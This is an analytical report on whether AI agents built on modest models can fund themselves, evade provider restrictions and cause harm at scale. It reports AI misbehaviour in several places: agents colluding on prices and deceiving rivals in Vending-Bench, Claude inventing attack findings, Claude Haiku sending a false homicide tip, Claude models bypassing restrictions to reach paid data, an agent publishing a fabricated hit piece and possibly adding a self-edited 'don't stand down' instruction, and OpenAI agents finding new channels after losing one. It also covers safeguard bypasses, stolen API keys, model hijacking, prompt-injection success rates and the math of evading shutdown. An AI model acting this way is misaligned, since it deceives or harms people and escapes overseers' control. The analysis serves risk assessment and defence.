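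The argument is strongest for harm that outlasts the agent. Even a modest model could cause some of this harm, for example, by publishing a faulty contract that other people put money into. An agent has to be much more capable to make a pyramid scheme attractive or to turn the proceeds into something useful without identifying itself. Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges can check identities and that issuers of major stablecoins, which are tied to the value of ordinary currencies, can freeze funds. Conway's agents pay with stablecoins, so their money is less safe from intervention than the general argument suggests.

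However, an agent may not need ordinary money. Qu and colleagues list services that sell model access directly for cryptocurrency, including OpenRouter.

The best-known case of an agent getting rich took little business skill. In 2024, people gave an agent called Truth Terminal a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency associated with it. After learning of the coin, the agent began to promote it, and its holding rose to more than $1 million. The model behind the agent was well below the frontier of 2026. But the gift became valuable because the agent was famous, and thousands of obscure agents could not all repeat its success. Qu and colleagues note that most agents with their own wallets still depend on issuing such coins.

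### Money the agent earns

The longest-running test of whether agents can earn money is Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. It has to negotiate with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and deal with late deliveries and refunds. Claude Opus 5 ended with an average of $11,182 over five runs, the highest result when TechFeed reported on it in July 2026. A good human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

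Large open-weight models also make money in this test. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the results in spring 2026, lists GLM-5.1 at $5,634, compared with $7,204 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was wider in July, when Andon Labs had three models compete directly. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, with about $3,200, which was still more than six times its starting money. Both open-weight models need more than modest hardware, so these results provide little evidence about an agent that runs on a home computer.

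An agent's willingness to cheat affects its income, as its ability does. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the competitors, which could email one another, began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then sold below it. Andon Labs' earlier *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 deceived others less than its predecessors did and also earned less. An agent designed to ignore the rules might therefore earn more than its model's ability would suggest, as long as nobody punishes it.

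Agents have done worse at running real businesses than simulated ones. Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025 and wrote that it "did not do particularly well". A second phase went better, but in December Anthropic still saw a wide gap between a capable shopkeeper and a completely robust one. Futurism describes a kiosk in a newspaper's offices where one agent ran sales and another acted as chief executive. The agents started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

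Those trials used models from 2025, and better models have made a very large difference in paid work. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves, citing the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent in their source scored 2.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 was only about two months old, so an agent selling this kind of work with a slightly older model would have had about half as many projects accepted. This supports the capability claim for skilled work, though the index doesn't subtract the cost of running the agents.

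For low-value work, the cost of the model can matter more than its quality. Qu and colleagues cite one person's report, by Benavides, of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. If each post took 5,000 tokens, the week's posts would take 10 million. The smallest model in AISLE's test, at $0.11 per million tokens, could write them for just over a dollar, while any model that cost more than $20 per million tokens would lose money. Running an agent around the clock adds to the expense. Qu and colleagues put the cost of one inexpensive system at roughly a dollar an hour, or $168 a week, which would leave only $32 of the $200.

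Competition could remove even that margin. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an online discussion, starts from a scenario in which an open-weight agent covers its own costs and people launch huge numbers of them. Its author gives something like this a 35% chance within a few years. One reply is that companies with cheaper computing power can run the same model for less and push prices below what a lone agent needs to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent needs only a narrow line of work or occasional profitable periods.

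The reply about competition seems right for ordinary lawful work, where being a runaway agent is no advantage. But it also applies to a runaway agent with a frontier model, so it doesn't support the capability claim.

### Money the agent steals

An agent that steals doesn't have to compete with honest companies, and smart contracts are unusually convenient targets because their code is public and they hold money. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues reported a simulated test of how well AI agents could steal from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took up to $4.6 million from the contracts that were exploited after the models' training data ended. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum.

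These contracts all had a flaw, so the researchers also had agents search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. This gives a direct test of the break-even condition:

| GPT-5's search | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Total cost of model calls | $3,476 |
| New flaws exploited | 2 |
| Simulated takings | $3,694 |
| Profit | $218 |

GPT-5 made only a small profit. The more valuable of the two flaws it found was worth about $2,500, so it would have lost at least $970 if it had found only one. The calculation also leaves out the cost of servers and of building the harness. In the tests on known flaws, each agent began with a million simulated coins to trade with, which a newly launched agent would not have.

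A cheaper model might have done better. At a tenth of the cost, it would have made about $2,150 if it had found only the more valuable flaw and lost about $350 if it had found neither. A much weaker model would have run a serious risk of finding neither, because the share of recent flaws that AI agents could exploit had risen from 2% to 56% in a single year. By mid-2026 people could download GLM-5.2, which matched a model newer than GPT-5 on general benchmarks, so open models probably now have the necessary ability too.

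Owning a capable model would not guarantee an income, though, because the money exposed by a flaw can be taken only once. Four days after the agents found one of the new flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. A volunteer rescued the money exposed by the other flaw. An agent has to find a flaw before its rivals and the defenders do, so its ability relative to other current models matters as well as its absolute ability.

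Persuading people to hand over money may take less capability. In RepliBench, models had some success at this with simulated people. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that small open models, after special training, could rival larger ones at changing people's political views. That is some reason to expect a modest model to be competent at fraud, but getting someone to send money is harder than shifting an opinion and may take weeks of contact with the victim.

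An agent can also steal computing power. If it runs an open-weight model on machines it has broken into, the owners of those machines pay for the electricity, and the largest item in the break-even condition disappears. The agent then needs no income and no model account, but it can no longer copy itself as just 50 kilobytes of text, because it has to bring a model with it. It also has to find vulnerable machines with enough memory to run the model. The Toronto worm usually managed the installation, but only after researchers had given it the administrator's password. An agent without the password would also have to break in, so for agents that run on stolen computing power, premise 4 depends on premise 3.

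## What provider restrictions stop

An agent on stolen computers doesn't pay for computing, but most agents depend on companies that could refuse to serve them. Premise 5 of the scaffolding argument is that these refusals don't stop an agent built on a modest model. Refusals by model providers clearly don't stop a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a graphics card at home, and the Toronto worm didn't use a commercial model provider either. But an agent may also need a rented server, a way to pay and access to its target, and somebody controls each of those.

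### Who can cut an agent off

| Who | What they can see | What they can do | What changes if the agent runs its own open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every request and reply, and the account behind them | Refuse a request or close the account | The provider drops out completely |
| Hosting company | The customer's account, and how much traffic and computing the server uses | Switch off the server | The server no longer makes frequent calls to a model provider, which could have given the agent away |
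| Payment service | Who pays whom, and how much | Refuse or freeze a payment | Payments for model calls stop, but payments for servers may continue |
| Owner of the target | Logins, network traffic and changes on their own machines | Repair flaws, block the agent or remove it | The owner keeps all these powers but can't get a warning from the model provider |

A provider's warning to victims can matter a lot. Claude models broke into three real organisations during tests, and neither of the two that Anthropic reached had noticed.

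If the agent instead buys access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, that company can see the agent's requests and refuse them, just as OpenAI or Anthropic could.

The essay on agent-file replication considers how people might shut down an agent that has copied itself to a new server. Its author expects the first difficulty to be noticing the agent, since it would look like any other web application that calls a language model. A hosting company could easily switch off an ordinary server, but not a network of machines with no central operator. A model provider could refuse to serve the agent, but the agent might then switch providers. Its card payments would be easier to stop than its cryptocurrency payments. People could also disable many agents at once by exploiting a security flaw in their shared harness, but developers fix such flaws quickly.

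The author concludes that shutting down an agent could be anything from simple to very difficult, and would be hardest if the agent used an open model and decentralised hosting. Even a successful shutdown may not last. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop the Emotet malware, but within a year it was spreading again.

For an agent without a sponsor, losing any one of these services can be fatal. Suppose that each day the model provider has a 10% chance of banning it, the hosting company a 3% chance of switching it off, and the payment service a 2% chance of freezing its money. The agent survives each day with probability

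0.90 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.86,

so it lasts about 7 days on average. If it runs its own model, the first factor disappears and it lasts about 20 days. An agent that needs ten days to save for each copy would leave 0.3 copies on average in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Removing the model provider could therefore decide whether such agents die out or spread, as long as the open model earns as much.

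A ban disrupts an agent less if it has a human operator who can open another account. If accounts last L days on average and replacing one takes R days, the agent works for a fraction L/(L + R) of the time. If accounts last ten days and take one day to replace, the agent loses about 9% of its working time. To raise the loss to 50%, the provider would have to ban accounts after an average of one day.

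### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a model provider cutting off a skilled attacker. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and named the group GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

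The attackers bypassed Claude's safeguards. They had built a harness that recorded the progress of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and connected Claude to common security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of those tools were open source, and the group's own code mainly connected them.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw in a target, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind the target, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The operators also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen logins and decided what data to take. They had to check Claude's results because it often overstated them and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported obtaining logins that did not work.

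The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, which doesn't establish how autonomous it was, because autonomy depends on who makes the decisions. Claude chose most of the methods, but people chose the targets and decided whether to continue at the most important points. Anthropic also inferred the figure from the pace and volume of requests to Claude, and couldn't see what the group did without it. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, written soon afterwards, describes the campaign as a skilled team getting help from a frontier model in a purpose-built harness. Irregular judged that frontier models still lacked the robustness and strategic coherence to run a whole campaign alone.

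The campaign doesn't show that the group needed a frontier model, since nobody knows how well a weaker one would have worked. A weaker model would probably have invented more findings and needed more checking, but a well-funded team might have accepted that. Claude's failure to recognise its own mistakes is a more serious problem when nobody checks the agent's work.

Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it identified them over ten days, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. This ended the group's use of those accounts, but not necessarily its access to the victims. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed that access to other teams, who could keep using it without Claude.

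A ban would also be less effective against the same campaign today. GLM-5.2 got as far on AISI's long simulated attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after detecting the campaign. By June 2026, a state-backed group could therefore probably have done the same work by running, on its own servers, a model that no company could withdraw.

### What a model provider sees

A model provider can often see an attack before there is a victim. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

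Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 on the user's apparent threat, Claude's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues conclude that it differed in its harness, which let Claude chain the techniques together and carry them out. They expect the harness to become the main sign of a dangerous user. This fits the scaffolding claim, but every user in the study had access to Claude, and nearly all had a capable model, so the study can't show how much harm they could do without one.

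Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to criminals, political activists and other states' spies. Anyone can download a harness that works in much the same way. Some of these operations ran for hours or days with little supervision, but people still usually chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money.

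Attackers also found ways around bans. Many stole API keys, the codes that let a program use a model on a customer's account. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals took a victim's key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

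Stolen API keys weaken account bans more than refusals. A ban cuts off the key's owner, and the thief can switch to another stolen key. But a provider that refuses requests because of their content will also refuse the thief's. Open-weight models let users get around both restrictions, because users can run them without a provider account and modify them to remove refusals.

In the hacking cases, Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none of Fable or Mythos, its most capable ones. The company says that extra safeguards make those two much less useful for attacks. It has also restricted access to Mythos, and it may have missed some misuse. Attackers did serious damage without the company's best models, but the strongest Opus models were close to the frontier, not modest.

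### Schneier's case against restrictions

Bruce Schneier argued on Schneier on Security in July 2026 that restrictions on frontier models will fail in the long term. He distinguishes skill from ability. Hacking required skill until experts wrote tools that unskilled people could use, and AI gives far more people the ability without the skill. He adds that long professional training usually teaches ethical rules along with skill, so people who skip it are less likely to feel bound by those rules.

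Schneier then rejects three restrictions. Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests, but people will pass around small open models that don't refuse. Developers can have their models report suspicious users, but a model on somebody's own computer won't, so he thinks reporting "could buy us a few months at best". Finally, developers could try to make models incapable of hacking. He thinks this is impossible without making them useless for defence, because repairing a flaw takes the same knowledge as exploiting it.

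The first two steps depend on his claim that small open models, especially groups of them working together, are "just as good as the frontier models". The measurements don't support that claim. The best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the frontier and far too large for a home computer, and the small models failed Zhou and Freeman's test of self-copying agents.

Cooperation helped the Toronto worm's small model attack weak machines, and it helped Anthropic's much stronger models find unknown flaws. But neither experiment shows that a group of small models can match a frontier model at finding such flaws.

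Schneier's estimate of a few months is more convincing because it is close to the measured lag of large open-weight models. The value of that delay depends on how defenders use it. With early access to a model such as Mythos Preview, they can fix flaws before a comparable open model arrives. The delay recurs with each new generation of models, so a five-month lag can give defenders a lasting advantage, although it does little for a business that never updates its software.

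His argument is therefore strongest for attacks on weak targets, where an open-weight model is already good enough, and weaker for attacks that need the best available model, which restrictions can prevent until open models catch up.

### Why criminals still use Claude and ChatGPT

Open models don't seem to have made provider restrictions irrelevant, because criminals still use monitored services. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, explained that open models still require considerable expertise and computing resources.

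Walton attributes the preference mainly to convenience. Claude and ChatGPT are ready to use within minutes, and 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code, which comes with a good harness. Some attackers used Haiku, Anthropic's small model, which suggests they don't need the most capable one. Hardware can't be the whole obstacle, because hosting companies sell access to GLM-5.2 and similar models.

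Other behaviour suggests that some criminals want the extra capability. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who stole an AI company's keys and then attacked about thirty more AI companies in four days. The criminal said the goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen approaches failed. There is also a black market in access to Claude. One group sold what it called discounted Claude access, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their logins. The buyers clearly wanted Claude, though a weaker model may have been enough for their purposes.

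The evidence probably understates the use of open models. Anthropic can see only the misuse of Claude, and when attackers run an open model on their own machines, nobody else receives a record of what it does. Investigators have to infer that from what the attackers leave behind.

If criminals use Claude only because it is convenient, a ban will push the more determined ones towards open models, and it will prevent less harm as those models become easier to use. If they need Claude's capability, a ban will prevent harm until an open model matches it. Tracking whether banned users give up, steal an API key or switch models would help show which is the case.

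For now, restrictions probably stop or slow many attackers who could in principle use an open model instead. A person who can't set up an open model is also less likely to notice an agent's mistakes. Axios describes the JadePuffer attack, in which a single hacker used agents to automate most of a ransomware operation, including negotiating with the victim. One agent rewrote attack code in 31 seconds. But Walton pointed out that the agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and had not encrypted the data in a way that allowed recovery. If so, the victim could have paid without the criminal getting the money or the victim getting the data back.

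Closed models may not keep their advantage in convenience. Axios reports that underground markets sell custom models, complete hacking services, and access to frontier models without their safeguards. Someone who buys such a service doesn't need to know how to run a model.

### An agent that runs on other people's models

In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent built to hijack other people's AI models and use them to plan its attacks. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent was meant to find vulnerable machines, break into them, steal logins and install software that mines cryptocurrency. About 74 tools carried out the actions, while the hijacked model decided what to do next.

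Symantec captured the instructions with a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators sent it their full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. The decoy never ran the tools, so Symantec recorded the attack's design but did not see it succeed. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, explains that most came from people or programs looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys, so the total is not a count of this agent's attacks.

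Neither Poireault nor Markovic names a model that the agent ran on, and the agent's design suggests that it had no fixed one. It looked for models that companies host themselves and for gateways to their paid commercial accounts, and most of these accept requests in the same format. The agent could therefore have switched between small open-weight models and leading closed ones, so the case can't show that a modest model was enough.

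A similar case gives more detail about the models. Michael Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, describes an automated attack tool that the security company Sysdig observed in June 2026 using an exposed model server. The tool asked for seven models by name:

| Type | Models requested |
|---|---|
| Small open-weight | Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-R1 8B, Qwen3.5 4B |
| Larger open-weight | A version of Llama 3.3 70B with its refusals removed |
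| Closed | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash |

None of these models was near the frontier in June 2026, and the three small ones can run on a home computer. But the developer was still building the tool and aimed it only at private practice targets, so its use of small models doesn't show that such models could break into real targets. Sysdig's Clark couldn't tell whether the tool was ultimately meant for crime, although using somebody else's server without permission was already a crime.

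Hijacking a model lets an agent avoid restrictions by three of the four parties in the table. The model's owner pays the bill, so the agent needs neither money nor a payment service for its model calls. If the model is open-weight and runs on the owner's machine, no model provider sees the requests. If the agent uses a company's commercial account, the provider can still refuse individual requests, but any ban applies to the company. The hosting company sees unusually heavy use of a legitimate customer's server.

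Hijacking also makes it easier for an agent to spread, because a copy needs only the address of a running model. Sysdig's Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions on exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign that resold the stolen access.

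But the agent can't choose how good its model is. A model with 4 or 8 billion parameters will probably struggle with long tasks, as the small models did in Zhou and Freeman's test. The agent also loses the model as soon as the owner adds a password or turns off the server. Thousands of owners each control one server, so no single company can stop the agent, and its survival depends on how many of them leave their models open.

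### When defenders are refused

Restrictions also stop people who are responding to an attack. *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, by fdaudens, describes what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's security team wanted to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which included real attack commands and exploits. When the team sent this material to frontier models through commercial services, the providers' filters blocked it as a request for help with an attack.

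The defenders used GLM-5.2 instead, which they could run on their own machines. This also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company. OpenAI had reduced refusals in the attacking agents for its test. fdaudens discloses having worked at Hugging Face until 2025.

A filter can be accurate and still block mostly legitimate requests. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 security requests, 1% of them from attackers, and its filter blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's. It blocks 900 malicious requests and 4,950 legitimate ones. Records of an attack are even harder to classify, since the attacker and the investigator may send the same commands.

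Providers can reduce this problem by checking who their users are. Guru and colleagues describe a programme in which Anthropic lets verified defenders do work it would otherwise restrict, while still blocking activities such as developing ransomware. However, a company under attack may not have time to apply. Attackers also have reason to steal verified access, and Anthropic has already found groups trying to reach restricted models through such programmes.

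Even an approved defender can lose access for unrelated reasons. In June 2026, as fdaudens recounts, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company temporarily suspended both models for everyone. A security team that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep working during such a suspension.

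## How the answer changes with the kind and size of harm

Whether a modest model is enough depends on the harm, because a longer task gives a weak model more chances to fail and providers more chances to notice the agent. An agent can put a false statement on a website after a handful of calls to its model. Breaking into a company's network takes hundreds or thousands of calls, and surviving for months without an owner takes far more.

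The table sorts harms into four levels, by how many people they affect and how hard it is to recover.

| Level | Example | Premises it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Local harm to a person or firm | A false accusation, a leaked file | Mainly premise 3: somebody has left a form, an account or a file open to the agent. The task may be very short, and the owner pays for it |
| Repeated crime at scale | Break-ins at thousands of online shops | Premises 1, 2 and 3. The criminal supplies the money, and premise 5 matters only if the agent uses a commercial service |
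| Disruption of many organisations | A worm that stops hospitals and ports in the same week | Premises 1, 2 and 3 for a great many targets at once, and premise 4 if the agent runs on its victims' computers |
| Catastrophe or lasting loss of control | Agents that companies and governments can't remove | All five, for months, against people who are trying to stop the agent |

### A false tip and a hostile blog post

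On 18 July 2026 an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) places in its "small, fast model class". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described the murder and had a form for tips. Haiku wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description of the killer.

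The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later.

Haiku 4.5 was nine months old in July and well below the frontier, so sending the false homicide tip did not require a frontier model. The main gap was in the model's instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A harness that blocked form submissions would have stopped the same model. A stronger model might not have submitted the form, but one case is not enough to tell. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude models bypassing restrictions to reach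 data that required a fee, and reports that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

An agent called MJ Rathbun did more damage in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, had rejected a small code change the agent proposed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. The post was about 1,100 words long, and some of its claims were invented.

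Nobody has established which model wrote it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's own site, The Shamblog, reproduces an account from the agent's owner, who came forward anonymously. The agent ran in OpenClaw, and the owner switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The owner didn't name the models, and the AI Incident Database lists an "unknown large language model".

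The owner says the agent worked with very little supervision. The owner's typical messages to it were "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies ordering the attack post or reading it before the agent published it. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval at 75%, that the owner directed or approved the post at 20%, and that a human wrote it while posing as an AI at 5%. The first explanation fits the agent's activity, which continued for 59 hours without a break and included long posts written too quickly for a person. But nobody can verify the owner's story, and the owner waited six days to tell it.

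If the owner's account is true, much of the trouble came from a text file describing the agent's personality. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down, but it had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. The owner doesn't know when that instruction appeared, so the agent may have added it while editing its own file.

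A modest model could probably have done the same. It would have needed to look up a person's public record, write an angry post and publish it with a command. In the office experiment by Li, Choe and colleagues, even the weakest model completed 39% of its tasks in OpenClaw once it had good instructions. Provider restrictions offer little protection against this kind of harm, because a request for a critical blog post looks ordinary. One of Shambaugh's readers, who was building a rival agent, pointed out that software requiring approval would have kept the post as a draft. That would have helped only if the agent's owner had read the draft before approving it.

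### Agents that outsiders turn on their owners

Local harm can also come from an outsider who plants instructions in something an agent reads. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well safety-trained models resist this. Its 120 cases cover five kinds of workplace and three channels (instruction files on the owner's machine, emails and web pages), with eight cases for each combination. In each case, the agent worked through more than 40 rounds of ordinary requests before it encountered the planted text. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful act, and they took the majority result of three runs.

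They ran five models in OpenClaw. They also ran one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Nanobot, a lighter harness, and in NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with limits on network connections and file access. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model and harness | Instruction files | Email | Web pages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 55.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
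| Claude Sonnet 4.6, NemoClaw | 58.3 | 58.3 | 20.8 | 45.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nanobot | 50.0 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenClaw | 72.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 55.0 |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw | 77.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, OpenClaw | 82.5 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 90.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the model and harness together, but their figures show a much clearer effect for the model. Switching models changed the overall rate by 35 points, while switching harnesses changed it by 8.6. With 120 cases in each group, a gap of 8.6 points would arise by chance about one time in six even if the harnesses were equally safe. NemoClaw's restrictions didn't help, possibly because some of the harm consisted of putting a false value into a document the agent was supposed to write, which limits on network connections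 can't prevent.

The results differed by model, and safety training seems a likelier explanation than capability. GPT-5.1 came out eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, but more of the attacks worked on GPT-5.1. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded a password or destroyed anything, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. The rates of unsafe actions on ClawsBench also did not follow capability. Wei and colleagues describe all five models as frontier models, so their experiment doesn't show how a modest one would behave.

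### Crime that repeats

A criminal who finds a weakness in one shop can look for the same weakness in all the others. Suppose 2% of 100,000 shops have it, and an agent breaks into a third of those 2,000, which was the success rate of Palisade's small Qwen model against deliberately vulnerable websites. One pass would give the criminal about 670 break-ins, compared with 2,000 for a model that succeeded every time.

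The extra break-ins matter only if the criminal can use them. In the cases Anthropic has described, people usually did the work of turning stolen data into money. If a gang has time to exploit only 100 break-ins a month, the weaker model already supplies more than the gang can handle. A better model would help mainly by doing the work that follows a break-in, such as negotiating with victims without making up a payment address.

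The supply of weak targets also shrinks. If 5% of the remaining vulnerable shops fix the weakness each week, about half will have fixed it after 14 weeks, and somebody has to add a new weakness to the harness. Adding one doesn't require a frontier model as long as other people publish instructions for exploiting it. The Toronto worm's small model could usually exploit new flaws once it had such instructions.

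For this kind of crime, then, the premises of the scaffolding claim are plausible together. The direct evidence for the claim still comes from laboratory tests, because the best-documented criminals have used Claude, often versions close to the frontier.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The most damaging worms of the past decade used no AI. In May 2017, WannaCry spread within days to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It relied on a Windows exploit developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, largely stopped the worm by registering a web address that it checked before doing any damage. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

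NotPetya followed in June 2017. The attackers, whom Western governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software. The worm used the same leaked exploit, but also collected passwords from the memory of each infected machine and used them to get into others. One unpatched computer could therefore expose patched computers on the same network. The worm spread far beyond Ukraine, and the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The White House later estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

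So disruption on this scale doesn't require a frontier model, since the attackers managed it without any model. They did need an exploit that worked on a huge number of machines, and they got it from a government's experts. An agent could help an attacker who lacks such an exploit in two ways.

One way is to find a different weakness on each machine, as the Toronto worm did with a small model. Stolen passwords gave NotPetya a little of this flexibility, and an agent would have much more, but it would spread slowly. The Toronto worm took about five days to spread from one machine to half of its network of 33, which is roughly four doublings, or one every 30 hours. Reaching 200,000 machines takes between 17 and 18 doublings, so at that rate it would need about three weeks, whereas WannaCry's victims had only hours to respond. The three-week estimate assumes an endless supply of machines as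 vulnerable as those in the laboratory, enough GPUs to run all the copies, and no response from defenders.

The other way is for an agent to discover a new flaw that many machines share, then use it in a conventional worm, which spreads at full speed without a model. This combination seems more dangerous than an agent that reasons about each target. Finding such a flaw also takes a much more skilled model, because experts have searched widely used software most thoroughly. Among open-weight models, GLM-5.3 is strong at building exploits for such software, but it is too big for a home computer.

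At this level, if somebody has leaked a suitable exploit, an ordinary program can spread it faster than a modest agent can. Without a leaked exploit, the agent can still attack neglected machines one at a time, but defenders have weeks to respond. Premise 3 holds for the neglected machines, but it is doubtful that it holds for enough important organisations at the same time.

### Can small harms add up to a large one?

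A defender of the scaffolding claim can reply that many small attacks might do as much damage as one large one. This is possible for financial damage, since 200,000 thefts of $50,000 each would equal the $10 billion in damage from NotPetya.

The reply is stronger if the attacks compete for the same scarce help. Suppose one team repairs all the damage in a region, and let ρ be the share of its capacity that the attacks take up. If attacks arrive at random and take varying times to repair, the average number of unresolved cases is

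ρ / (1 − ρ).

A security team working at 45% of capacity has less than one open case on average. If cheap agents double the number of attacks, the team is at 90% of capacity and averages nine open cases. Beyond 100%, the backlog grows without limit, even though no single attack has become more serious. Regional utilities and healthcare providers are especially exposed because many already struggle to keep up with ordinary security practice.

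Many small harms from modest agents could therefore produce disruption at the third level, particularly if they hit hospitals. They seem less likely to produce the fourth. Most victims of separate thefts can recover while the rest of the economy works normally. Lasting loss of control requires agents that survive attempts to remove them, and each modest agent remains easy to remove once somebody finds it, however many thefts the agents commit in total.

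### Agents that nobody can remove

In March 2026 security researchers described the kind of agent that the highest level would require, which they called a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent. It could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision, with the competence of a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency. It would need five abilities besides skill at breaking in, and existing agents have each of them only in part.

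| Ability | Closest results so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Set up and maintain its own computers and software | GLM-5.2 spread a working model to eight test devices | The devices required no break-in, and nobody tried to remove the copies |
| Coordinate many copies | About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages and files during the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion | They depended on a file store that OpenAI owned |
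| Obtain money and computing power | Models did well at renting servers in simplified tests, and GPT-5 made a simulated profit of $218 from thefts | A long record of paying all its own costs in the real world |
| Avoid detection and shutdown | OpenAI's agents found a new way to communicate within two days of losing the old one | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion within a week |
| Adapt and improve itself | Notes from earlier agents raised a small model's success at installing another model from 45% to as much as 84% | The notes left the model itself unchanged |

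Most of the closest results come from large models. The exception is the last row, where a small model got better at one repeated job. A runaway agent could also improve by downloading a newer open-weight model, but the good ones need data-centre hardware, which it would have to rent or steal. The strongest evidence of AI improving AI comes from inside AI companies, where METR (2026) found agents doing significant engineering work.

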